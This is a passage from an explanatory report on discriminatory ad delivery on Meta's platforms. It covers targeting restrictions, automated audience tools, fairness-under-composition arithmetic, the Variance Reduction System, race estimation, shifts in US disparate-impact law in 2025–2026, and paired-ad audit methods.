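Customer lists remain the largest gap in the targeting limits. An employer can upload a list of past applicants, most of them men, and show its job ad only to them. Meta's *2024 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* announced that from March 2025 certain lists would become ineligible for housing, job and finance ads. Advertisers would also have had to certify that their remaining lists did not rely on certain kinds of information. In May 2025, Meta's *Version 23.0* (2025) stated that the rollout "will not proceed" and gave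 no reason. Meta's general ban on discrimination still covers these lists, but it relies on advertisers to comply, and feature restrictions were supposed to reduce that reliance.

Meta also reopened its automated audience tools to regulated advertisers. One of them, Advantage+ Audience, lets Meta's software look for viewers beyond the audience the advertiser describes when it predicts better results. In December 2024, Meta told developers on a web page that it had disabled this kind of expansion for regulated campaigns, and its software returned an error to anyone who tried it. The May 2026 version of the page lists Advantage+ Audience among the features that work with the label, along with tools that look beyond an advertiser's chosen interests and customer lists.

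Meta made the change during 2025. *Meta's AI comes for housing and financial services ads*, an article in the ad agency newsletter The Thread, reported the rollout and added that advertisers still could not target by age or gender. Jon Loomer's *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting* describes finding the tool switched on by default in regulated campaigns while one of Meta's help pages still listed a related tool as unavailable. About a year and a half before the rollout, Meta had opened its automated shopping campaigns to the same categories.

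Loomer welcomed the change and could not see how the tool might discriminate, since it widens audiences. Widening can offset bias in the advertiser's own targeting. If the Columbus firm targets people interested in lorries, who are probably mostly men, the software may add people who never showed that interest, including women. But the software selects the people it predicts will respond.

Meta's earlier Special Ad Audience tool did not use gender, but it still built almost entirely male audiences from lists of men. The 2022 settlement ended its use for housing ads. Meta also withdrew it for job and credit ads, describing it in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for Housing, Employment and Credit Advertisers* (2022) as "an early way to address concerns".

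Advantage+ Audience may work differently enough to avoid the same fault. Anyone could check by repeating the old test of uploading a list of men, switching on expansion and counting the women who see the ad. Meta reopened the tools while the 2022 settlement was in force. The settlement gave the government 30 days to object to any new targeting option for housing ads, but it is unclear whether an automated tool that picks viewers for the advertiser counts as one.

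### Withdrawing the ads altogether

On 6 October 2025 Meta stopped carrying ads about social issues, elections and politics in the European Union, blaming the EU's new law on the transparency and targeting of political advertising. When lawmakers agreed the outline in November 2023, Meyer reported that the law would bar platforms from targeting political ads with personal data unless the person had supplied the data and given separate, explicit consent. The law would also forbid using data revealing ethnic origin or political opinions.

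The law regulates how political ads reach their audience but does not ban them, so the complete withdrawal was Meta's choice. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* makes one exception, for election authorities publishing the time, place and manner of voting. Meta also refuses ads about state and local elections in Washington State.

A total ban on political ads is the most complete form of withholding features. It prevents parties from misleading voters through ads, and Meta does not have to decide which claims are false. But honest campaigners also lose the ability to advertise. This probably hurts new parties with few followers most, since established parties can reach many voters through free posts on their own pages. Those posts can still carry the same false claims, although parties can no longer pay to show them to a wider audience.

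### The same picture from another tool

An advertiser without Meta's image generator can use another company's and upload the result. Outside the EU, Meta's political ad rules let a campaign use a photorealistic picture of an invented person made with a third-party AI tool, as long as the campaign discloses this.

The objection is right about a single picture. The Columbus firm could make an image of a woman at the wheel elsewhere in a minute, and the auction should treat it the same, since Meta's prediction depends on the picture and not on the program that made it. Withholding the feature would also hardly hinder anyone set on deceiving people with one convincing fake.

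One argument for the restriction is that an advertiser who uploads one ad to Meta may end up running dozens of versions without having read them all closely. Meta's text tool turns one line into several. Its background tool makes several versions of an image, and Meta then delivers the one the audience is most likely to respond to. Loomer's list for 2025 also includes software that tailors text to different types of customer, rewords key phrases as overlays and translates captions.

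At that scale, rare errors become likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one generated text in fifty makes a false promise and that the errors are independent. A lender that publishes 80 texts then has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80 per cent, of publishing at least one false promise. If Meta's software shows the version that draws the most clicks to more people, and "unbeatable rates" draws more than "low rates", the false version gets the most viewers. A careful lender would catch some of the errors, but the risk of spreading false promises this way is the best reason to keep such tools from lenders, even though other image generators are easily available.

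The reply works less well for discrimination. In the Columbus example, women never saw the ad because their predicted click rate was slightly too low for it to win the auction. An automatic variation that appealed to women might have raised that rate enough. Without the tool, the firm runs its one photograph of a van and only men see it. But variation might just as easily widen the gap, if the software found a version that appealed even more to men and the firm's whole budget went to showing it to them.

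The restriction probably also removes more variation from small advertisers than from large ones, whose ads reach the most people. A large lender's agency can write hundreds of texts with outside software and submit them through Meta's programming interface. Loomer notes that Meta no longer recommends keeping to six ads per audience, and its newer system for retrieving ads can handle far more versions. Meta's software then chooses among the agency's texts as it would among versions it had generated itself. A landlord with one flat to let is unlikely to go to that trouble.

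Researchers could settle part of this by counting ad versions. Meta opens features to different categories and countries at different times, so they could compare the number of versions per campaign before and after a tool arrives, using unregulated advertisers as a control. Political ads are the easiest place to start because Meta keeps them in a public library for seven years, and the library holds more than 18 million American entries. If regulated campaigns ran about as many versions without the tools as with them, the advertisers had found substitutes.

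Meta could provide more evidence. Since June 2026 it has used software to detect ad images made with outside AI tools, and it could report how often these appear in job and loan ads compared with ordinary ones. It could also run an experiment through its early release programme, which already gives new tools to a small share of advertisers and lets Meta take them back. Meta could give the text generator to randomly chosen lenders, then compare how many ad versions each group published and how many complaints per viewer it drew. If the lenders with the generator published many more versions and drew more complaints per viewer, withholding it would be preventing some deception. If the two groups looked the same, the restriction would be slightly inconveniencing lenders without protecting anyone.

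## The case for controlling who sees the ad

Regulators, civil-rights groups and researchers who audit ad platforms think the harm comes from who gets to see ads for homes, jobs and loans. They want a rule to limit the difference between the people who see an ad and the people who could have seen it, whatever tools the advertiser used. HUD made this argument against Facebook in 2019, as did the Justice Department in 2022. Private lawyers had made it earlier. Peter Romer-Friedman, who worked on several of the cases Facebook settled in 2019, told ProPublica that his side had been making the same point about the delivery algorithm for nearly a year in an age-discrimination case.

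A federal housing rule gives this view some legal support. It forbids choosing "media or locations" for an ad in a way that keeps information about homes from part of the market because of a protected trait. A rental agent who advertised only in a club with no Black members would break it. HUD charged Facebook under the same rule.

### The argument in steps

1. The advertiser targets everybody, or nearly everybody.
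2. The platform predicts who will respond and picks viewers accordingly.
3. The viewers differ by sex or race from the audience the advertiser asked for.
4. Only the platform can see this difference or change it, so the rule has to bind the platform.

Feature restrictions help to make the first step true, since an employer on Facebook must now include all adults, regardless of sex. But a Facebook help page, which the Department of Justice quoted in its complaint, told advertisers that targeting broadly means "mostly relying" on Facebook's delivery system. The platform therefore makes the choices that a restriction takes away from the advertiser. For this reason, the government asked the court for more than limits on targeting options, including an order against any policy that failed to ensure that "all segments of Facebook's users" received housing ads without regard to protected traits.

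The fourth step is a little too strong. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) noted in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that Facebook's reports to advertisers broke down an ad's results by age, sex and location. The Columbus firm could therefore have noticed that only men saw its ad, but not a racial gap. On LinkedIn, whose reports gave neither age nor sex, it could not have noticed either problem. Noticing would not have helped much, because the firm could raise its bid for everyone but could not aim extra money at women. The Special Ad Category bars targeting by sex, which stops employers from seeking women out as well as from excluding them.

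According to the same 2021 audit, skew can come from the advertiser's targeting, the platform's optimisation, the goal the advertiser picks, or outside circumstances such as who is online and what rivals bid for them. An outcome rule covers all of these, so a regulator doesn't have to prove which one produced the gap. But it also makes the platform responsible for some things it did not choose, such as how much a shop will pay to reach women.

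### Fair parts, unfair whole

Feature restrictions are least able to prevent unfairness caused by competition from other advertisers. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that advertisers who each behave fairly can produce an unfair result when they compete for the same person.

They start from a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for some purpose should have similar chances. Each purpose, or task, has its own measure of distance between two people, from 0 for no relevant difference up to 1. If *p* is the chance that an advertiser bids for a person, an advertiser is fair when, for any two people *u* and *v*,

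**|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ distance between u and v for that task**

Two people can be identical as job candidates and far apart as buyers of furniture.

Dwork and Ilvento's example has one ad space and two advertisers, one offering a job and the other selling household goods. The names and numbers here are invented. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so their distance for that task is 0, and the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8. Ana is likelier to buy household goods. Their distance for that task is 0.4, and the shop bids for her with probability 0.6 and for him with probability 0.2. Both advertisers are fair. The shop has more money and wins whenever both bid, so the job ad appears only when the shop stays out:

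- for Ana, (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32
- for Ben, (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64

Ben and Ana are equally qualified for the job, but Ben is twice as likely to see it. The gap between their chances is the employer's probability multiplied by the difference between the shop's two probabilities, or 0.8 × 0.4. It closes only if the shop treats Ana and Ben alike.

The gap in this example comes from the shop, not from any prediction that Ana would ignore the job. Restricting the employer's tools would not reduce it, because the employer was already fair. No Special Ad Category rule applies to the shop, because household goods are not a regulated category.

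Letting the job ad win every contested space would fix the problem for Ana and Ben, but it would not work in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ, and any rule for settling contested spaces, some fair advertisers will combine unfairly. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, so they cite field studies of real ads and add a small simulation to argue that it is common. They also prove that parts which look unfair can add up to a fair system. A regulator therefore can't safely clear or condemn the system by inspecting one part, which is a good reason to measure who saw the ad.

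They propose a fix that needs no cooperation between advertisers. The platform picks one advertiser at random and lets only that one decide whether to bid. With a coin toss, Ana and Ben each see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is a little higher than before for Ana and much lower for Ben. The platform loses too, because the space stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser declines. Ana's chance of seeing either ad falls from 92 to 70 per cent, and Ben's falls from 84 to 50 per cent.

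Correcting the gap between men and women can also hide a worse one. Suppose 20 of 100 women are new mothers, and the shop values them so highly that it wins every ad space shown to them. The employer notices that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for all women until it reaches 50 of the 100 women and 50 of 100 men. It now reaches both sexes equally, but no new mother has seen the job. The employer may not even know who the new mothers are, since parental status seldom appears in hiring data and may be illegal to collect. The VRS would miss this gap in a housing ad because it does not correct for familial status.

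### Remedies for uneven delivery

The Justice Department chose the VRS, which matches an ad's viewers to its eligible audience and leaves the platform's predictions in place. In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the department said it had concluded that the system would substantially reduce the difference between the two audiences. Matching requires nothing from advertisers or users, and it works on every cause of skew, including the shop's bids. It assumes that the eligible audience is the right benchmark and that outsiders will believe the measurements. Verfassungsblog (2022) reported an early objection from Shoshana Wodinsky, an expert on advertising technology, that Meta was asking people to trust it to replace one black box with another, less discriminatory one.

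Another proposal is to switch prediction off. In 2025 Imana and colleagues suggested letting users turn off relevance optimisation for housing, job and credit ads while keeping it for entertainment and shopping. The 2021 audit had raised the blunter possibility of platforms having to disable goals such as clicks for job ads if those goals skew delivery. That would be a feature restriction, but one aimed at delivery. Both ideas assume that prediction causes most of the harm. Neither would help the Columbus firm if its ad lost the auctions to reach women only because rivals bid more.

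Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, propose letting each user choose a few categories of ad, such as jobs or credit, and making the mix of ads within any category fair. They gave up on fairness in every category at once because advertisers compete harder for some users than for others, so no auction can achieve it and also serve users well. In some constructed cases, such fairness leaves every user worse off. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, showed how to combine fairness within each category with fairness between categories, meaning that no user would prefer another's mix of categories.

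In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a set of minimum standards from the civil-rights group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) likewise wants platforms to ask users what they want and act on the answer. But many users will probably never open the settings page, and for them the outcome will depend on the platform's default.

An advertiser could also split its budget between separate campaigns for each group. Lodewijk Gelauff and colleagues tested a version of this in 2020. The 2025 audit used a simpler one, with a quarter of the money each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. This split reached more people than the VRS did for the same money. A regulated advertiser is not allowed to target by sex and rarely knows anyone's race, so Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta split the budget, as it already does for other purposes. They concede that equal budgets may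 not reach equal audiences. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 for men and $20 for women, the Columbus firm's $500, split equally, buys 25,000 impressions for men and 12,500 for women.

### Choosing the baseline

Any rule about outcomes needs a baseline, which is the audience make-up that would count as fair. The Department of Justice and Meta agreed to weight each person in the eligible audience by the number of ads of any kind that person saw in the past 30 days. Suppose the Columbus audience has 40,000 men who saw 600 ads each and 40,000 women who saw 400 each. Men then make up 60 per cent of the baseline. The table compares one ad, whose viewers are 60 per cent men, with that baseline and two others.

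| Baseline | Men's share of it | Verdict on the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Ads seen in the past 30 days | 60% | No skew |
| People, each counted once | 50% | 10 points towards men |
| Qualified people, if the job needs a lorry licence and men hold nine in ten | 90% | 30 points towards women |

The last row follows the 2021 audit, which measured skew against qualified and available users because American law lets employers select on genuine job requirements. A platform could use that baseline to excuse a lot of skew, since the platform itself would estimate who is qualified.

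Ebadolahi objects that the 2022 baseline depends on past delivery, and wants goals that don't depend on it. The objection is fair but probably not very damaging, because the weights count every kind of ad and so mostly reflect how long people spend on the apps. A woman whom Facebook never showed a housing ad still counts in full if she saw plenty of other ads. Upturn's other complaint, that the settlement counts impressions rather than people, is stronger. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as having no skew.

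It also matters whether the rule judges each ad separately or all the ads a person sees. Dwork and Ilvento point out that a student mostly needs a place at only one college. By that logic, it might be enough for men to see the drivers' job and women to see a similar warehouse job. In the government's housing test with two neighbouring towns, however, Black and white users could all see ads for homes, but Facebook steered them towards homes in different towns. Counting the housing ads each person saw would not detect this steering, which the complaint argued reinforces segregation.

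### Estimating race

To match viewers by race, Meta has to estimate it. The 2022 settlement allows Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live. Suppose that, among people with a certain surname, 40 per cent are Black and 60 per cent white, and that a postcode is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans but one in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that a person with that surname in that postcode is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or two in three. The method can use postcodes, which the 2019 agreement stopped housing advertisers from using to target ads.

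This is in tension with the government's complaint, which accused Facebook both of feeding data about protected traits into its algorithms and of failing to correct the results. Correcting the results requires some knowledge of users' protected traits. As a compromise, the settlement uses estimates of those traits only to calculate totals, with privacy protections, and never to label an individual.

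Meta has also acknowledged that its model's estimates can be less accurate for people of colour, according to Albert's *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads*. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the ACLU, responded that Meta does not need a perfect model to reduce bias. But he said auditors do need to know how many users the model could not classify, and Meta had not told them. Muhammad Ali, lead author of the 2019 audit, told Albert that the method would not work in countries such as India, because it relies on American census data and India has no comparable data linking surnames to caste.

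### False ads and a remedy that is "not a solution"

An outcome rule does not address whether an ad is true. If a swindler advertises a flat that does not exist and the VRS works perfectly, the ad reaches each group in proportion and meets the standard. Ali raised the related problem that people who read about dieting may get a stream of weight-loss ads, and people who gamble may get ads for online slot machines. Delivery itself causes this harm, but matching viewers by sex and race would not stop it, since people of every sex and race are at risk. None of Upturn's minimum standards covers false claims, so anyone who accepts the outcome argument still needs a separate rule for content.

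Some of the harshest critics of the 2022 remedy accept its premise. In 2023 the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch published *Not a solution*, John Albert's critique of the VRS. His companion article for the German site Netzpolitik calls the system more of a band-aid. It covers a few kinds of ad in one country, the outside reviewer worked from spreadsheets that Meta supplied, and Meta's software still optimises for clicks. Albert wants independent researchers to run their own tests, using accounts that imitate ordinary users or data that users donate. He suspects that Meta may have to change its business model.

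Ebadolahi draws a more modest conclusion, that the next system should fix this one's faults. It should cover big campaigns as well as small ones, open its data to outside auditors, and never close a gap in who sees an ad merely by showing the ad to fewer people. It should also cover insurance, education and health care. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* also criticizes these gaps in coverage, though Meta had planned to bring insurance ads into the system from January 2025. Ali doubts that extensions will ever catch up, because each new country or type of ad needs its own engineering and remains, in his words, "a narrow vertical".

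## The case against treating uneven delivery as discrimination

Many platforms, advertisers and lawyers do not accept that an uneven audience is wrong in itself. They argue that men may be more interested than women in a driving job, or that other advertisers may have raised the price of reaching women. They add that the platform may not be legally responsible for the gap, whatever its cause.

The claims about interest, price and legal responsibility each need their own evidence, though people often treat them as one. An experiment showing that women click on the drivers' ad as often as men would refute the claim about interest but not the claim about price. The claim about legal responsibility depends on statutes and court decisions.

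### Real differences in interest

Even researchers who want to correct skew accept that matching ads to interests has benefits. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a state government to even out the audience for its Google ads. They explain that platforms use relevance predictions to filter out spam and get advertisers more responses. Citing Baumann and colleagues, they add that if groups respond to an ad at different rates, equal delivery reduces responses even when the platform's predictions are perfect.

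In the Columbus example, 2 per cent of men and 1.5 per cent of women click on the drivers' ad. The firm would get 200 clicks from ten thousand views by men, but only 175, an eighth fewer, if those views were split equally between men and women.

The argument justifies skew only up to the difference in interest. On the same figures, men would get 57 per cent of the views if Meta showed the ad in proportion to interest, but in the simplest version of the example they get all of them. A platform that defends skew this way therefore has to show how large the difference in interest is, and that the skew is no larger.

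Meta can't tell from its ordinary click records whether men and women differ in their interest in a job, because those records cover only the people it chose to show the ad to. To find out, it would have to show the ad to a random sample of the men and women in the audience and count applications as well as clicks, since people also click out of curiosity.

American courts have sometimes accepted the argument that unequal outcomes reflect differences in interest. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for the retailer Sears against the EEOC, partly because Sears had evidence from surveys and its managers' testimony that women were less interested than men in selling on commission. A platform that pointed only to its own click predictions would have much weaker evidence.

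The main reply is that a prediction trained on past behaviour can reproduce past exclusion, as the Justice Department argued about mothers and housing ads. Corpus and Koenecke add that relevance scores may rest on stereotypes. They cite Ali and colleagues' finding that Facebook showed bodybuilding ads to audiences that were more than 80 per cent male. That example is weak because more men than women probably want to see bodybuilding ads.

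Corpus and Koenecke's own example is better. The state agency was advertising grants and advice for people starting businesses, and women own only 39 per cent of American businesses. Software that learns from current responses to business ads may correctly predict that men will respond more, and so show them most of the grant ads. That would help preserve the gap the agency wanted to close, so a platform can't answer the objection by proving that its predictions are accurate.

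### Prices set by other advertisers

The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker argued that an ad for science and technology jobs reached more men than women because women cost more to reach. This explanation does not depend on women's preferences. A group can cost more to reach because other advertisers are competing for it or because fewer of its members use the platform.

On this view, neither the employer nor the platform is at fault. To support it, a platform would need to publish what each group cost to reach while the ad ran and show that the gap in delivery closed when the advertiser raised its bid. Meta has these figures, but they are mostly unavailable to outsiders.

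An auditor can partly control for competition from other advertisers by running two job ads at the same time, for the same audience and with the same budget. The high price of showing ads to women could explain why both ads reach mostly men, but it can't easily explain why one reaches far more men than the other.

A woman who never saw the job ad has lost the same chance whether Meta predicted she would ignore it or a shop outbid the employer, so a high price does not show that nobody was harmed. At the prices in the budget-splitting example, $10 per 1,000 views for men and $20 for women, showing the ad 25,000 times to each sex would cost the firm $750 instead of $500. The firm could pay the extra $250, or Meta could charge it less. It is fair for Meta to bear some of the cost, since it collects the higher prices that advertisers pay to reach women.

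In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a defence based on average costs when it stopped a Los Angeles city department from charging women more than men for the same pension, even though women live longer on average and so cost the fund more. But the department had sorted its employees by sex, whereas an ad auction sets a price for each person. The decision would help a plaintiff who could show that a platform had used sex to set prices, but it would help much less if prices depended only on competition for individual users.

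### The qualification defence

Title VII lets an employer advertise for one sex where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the job can't be done without it. For example, a theatre casting a female role may ask for a woman. The exception is narrow and does not cover race.

A broader defence applies to neutral practices. Once a plaintiff shows that a hiring practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A firm that requires a lorry licence will hire mostly men, but it can defend the requirement because its drivers need the licence.

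In 2021, Imana and colleagues expected platforms to defend skewed delivery in a similar way, by arguing that an ad had gone to people qualified for the job. If an auditor found that an ad for lorry drivers reached more men than an ad for nurses, the platform could reply that more men hold lorry licences and more women are nurses. The comparison could not show whether Meta had favoured men or qualified people.

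The auditors therefore paired ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. The pizza chain Domino's and the grocery delivery service Instacart both need delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are mostly women. Anyone qualified for one job is about equally qualified for the other, so qualifications can't explain why the Domino's ad would reach a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. The auditors found this kind of skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

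The method would find no difference between the ads if Facebook underestimated women's interest in both jobs and showed both ads to audiences that were 70 per cent male. It also does not rule out differences in interest, since women may prefer shopping for groceries to carrying pizzas. The qualification defence concerns what the job requires, so a platform that attributed uneven delivery to differences in interest would need separate evidence, as Sears did.

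It is also unclear how well the defence fits a platform that ranks people by their chance of clicking. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She was writing about software that scores job applicants. Someone's chance of clicking on an ad is weak evidence of whether they can drive a van. But an ad does not reject anybody, and a court may decide that showing it to one person and not another isn't a selection procedure.

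### Whose responsibility the gap is

A platform can admit that its delivery is uneven and still deny that it has broken the law. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and it is unsettled whether an ad platform falls under it. The Columbus firm also chose clicks as its goal. Imana and colleagues note that if women click less often, the firm may have unknowingly asked for the uneven delivery, and Section 230 might then protect the platform. They took no position on the legal question.

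Critics of disparate-impact law argue that only intended discrimination should be unlawful. HUD (2026) argued in an August notice that an organisation may not know its practices have unequal results until it investigates. To avoid being sued, HUD said, the organisation has to study the race of the people affected and may then change its decisions to even out the numbers. In HUD's view, the law pushes organisations into treating people differently by race, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. HUD also called the usual racial categories arbitrary.

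HUD was writing about organisations that receive federal money, but its argument bears directly on Meta's VRS, which adjusts bids in response to estimates of viewers' race. A critic who accepts HUD's reasoning would say that Meta did not discriminate by race until it adopted the VRS as a remedy.

This objection is serious against balancing audiences by race but weaker against disparate-impact law as a whole. A platform could stop optimising job ads for clicks without knowing anybody's race, and would need racial data only to check whether the change had worked. The law also allows unequal results that a defendant can justify.

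Both sides agree that statistics about outcomes can be used to "smoke out" hidden intent. The phrase appears in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and in a June 2026 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law. According to the extract in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel would impose liability only when unequal effects strongly suggest intent.

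Under that standard, a case against a platform would depend on what its staff knew. The Justice Department's allegation that Facebook expected its algorithms to bring back the bias in 2018 would matter a great deal. A platform that had never measured its own delivery would be at less legal risk, which would give it a reason not to measure it.

### Federal law in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can. The order is based on the view that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes" (quoted in Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). Several agencies have since acted on it.

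| Agency | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Removes disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money | Final, December 2025 |
| HUD | Removes its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act | Proposed January 2026; no final rule by November |
| HUD | Removes disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money | Proposed August 2026; no final rule by November |
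| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Removes disparate impact from the credit rules | In force since 21 July 2026 |
| EEOC | Withdraws its guidelines on testing hiring practices for disparate impact | Sent to the White House for review, October 2026 |

HUD's January proposal matters more for advertising than its August one, because the August one concerns recipients of federal housing money and platforms don't sell ads in that capacity. In January HUD proposed to leave disparate-impact questions under the Fair Housing Act to the courts. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision recognising such claims would still stand, but plaintiffs would lose HUD's written test for deciding them, as Lehman (2026) points out in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. The proposal would keep HUD's separate rule against choosing "media or locations" in a discriminatory way, though a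 court might now require proof of intent under it.

In 2024, HUD issued guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to digital ads, including how platforms deliver them. In 2025, it revoked fair-housing guidance that it considered inconsistent with the statute, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The digital-advertising guidance was probably among the documents it revoked. Guidance does not create law, but HUD had used this document to tell platforms that the government considered ad delivery part of their legal responsibility.

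The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has changed its position the most. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau's final rule rests on the view that discrimination "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to an action's effects.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate and no longer on encouraging messages aimed at certain groups. A lender whose encouraging loan ads reach mostly white users is therefore unlikely to break the bureau's rules unless it meant to exclude others. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objected in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the change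 substantially weakens protection for prospective borrowers.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may still read the credit statute differently. HUD's notice relies on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The same decision lets a judge reject the CFPB's new reading.

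In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that hiring procedures are "presumptively job-related", which would make them much harder to challenge. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders replied that the office had relied on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

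Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC. Title VII still allows disparate-impact claims because Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991, and only Congress can remove them. The EEOC can decide not to bring such claims, and its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 puts intentional discrimination first, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

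Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they cannot easily replace the government in advertising cases, because people rarely learn of ads they never saw. If federal agencies stop running experiments like those behind the 2022 complaint, few victims will be able to find the evidence themselves.

### The states

Fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance in September 2026 saying that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and that they will enforce it. The states are California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. The guidance restates existing law and creates no new duties.

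In December 2025, New Jersey, which did not join the guidance, adopted detailed disparate-impact rules covering housing, employment and lending, and New York wrote disparate impact into its employment discrimination law. California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

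National Law Review advises employers that operate in several states to follow the strictest state's rules. A platform could likewise correct its ad delivery everywhere, or it could correct delivery only in the fourteen states, since it knows roughly where its users are. Ohio is not one of the fourteen, so a woman in Columbus who missed the drivers' job would have to rely on Title VII and Ohio's own discrimination law, and she would need a lawyer willing to bring the case.

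## Does delivery stay uneven when the advertiser targets neutrally?

To win such a case, the woman in Columbus would have to show that the platform kept the driving job ad from her, but she cannot see who received it. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who buy ads, target them neutrally and count who sees them.

Two early tests of Google ads, described in a 2021 audit by Imana and colleagues, found uneven delivery but could not identify the cause. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names common among Black babies were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record. Datta and colleagues later found that female accounts saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs. The advertisers, their competitors or Google's software could each have caused these gaps.

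### How a paired-ad audit works

Since 2019 auditors have dealt with this problem by running ads in pairs, a method that Ali and colleagues introduced:

1. The auditors build one audience, half men and half women or half Black and half white, and target two ads at it. The ads differ in one respect, such as the job on offer.
2. They give both ads the same budget, goal and schedule, and start them together.
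3. They collect the platform's report on who saw each ad.
4. They compare the two sets of viewers and test whether chance could explain the difference.

A single ad's audience is weak evidence of biased delivery, because competing bids or the mix of people online that day could also skew it. Paired ads face the same competition and the same mix of people, so the auditors compare the two audiences with each other rather than with an even split of men and women.

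The usual test divides the gap between the two ads by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

**z = (share A − share B) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here *p* is the share in both audiences combined, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of viewers. Suppose ads A and B each reach 2,000 people, and women make up 55 per cent of A's audience and 48 per cent of B's. The pooled share is 0.515, the standard error is 0.0158, and z is 0.07 ÷ 0.0158, or about 4.4. Auditors commonly treat a z above 1.96 as significant, because chance alone produces a gap that large only about one time in 20. It would produce a z of 4.4 or more about once in 100,000 tries. With 200 viewers per ad, the same seven-point gap has a standard error of 0.05 and a z of 1.4, so the auditors could not rule out chance.

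Facebook does not report viewers' race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location, using North Carolina's public voter file, which records each voter's name, address and race. They uploaded lists of white voters from the Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington areas and Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. They then counted a viewer in Raleigh, for example, as white. About a tenth of the ads went to people outside all these areas, whose race they could not infer.

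A weakness of this design is that Raleigh and Charlotte may differ in ways unrelated to race. Auditors can address this by building a second audience with the areas swapped and running the ads again. Imana and colleagues used the same method with counties to infer sex on LinkedIn.

### Job and housing ads on Facebook, 2019

Ali and colleagues published their results in April 2019, days after HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination. Facebook had told HUD there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part.

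The researchers ran ads for eleven kinds of job, from doctor to lumberjack, each with five different pictures. All the ads ran for 24 hours, were targeted at the same audience and had clicks as their goal. The people who saw the lumber ads were 90 per cent men and 72 per cent white. Those who saw the supermarket cashier ads were 85 per cent women, and those who saw the taxi driver ads were 75 per cent Black. Janitor ads went mostly to women and to Black users. The researchers compared every pair of jobs, and most of the differences stayed statistically significant after they corrected for making 55 comparisons.

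Rival advertisers can't easily account for this, since the lumber ads and the cashier ads went in opposite directions.

The racial figures for jobs are less reliable than the figures for sex. Ali and colleagues inferred users' race from where they lived. They ran their housing ads again with the areas for each race swapped, but they didn't do this for the job ads. If people around Charlotte wanted taxi work more than people around Raleigh did, that difference would look like a racial gap.

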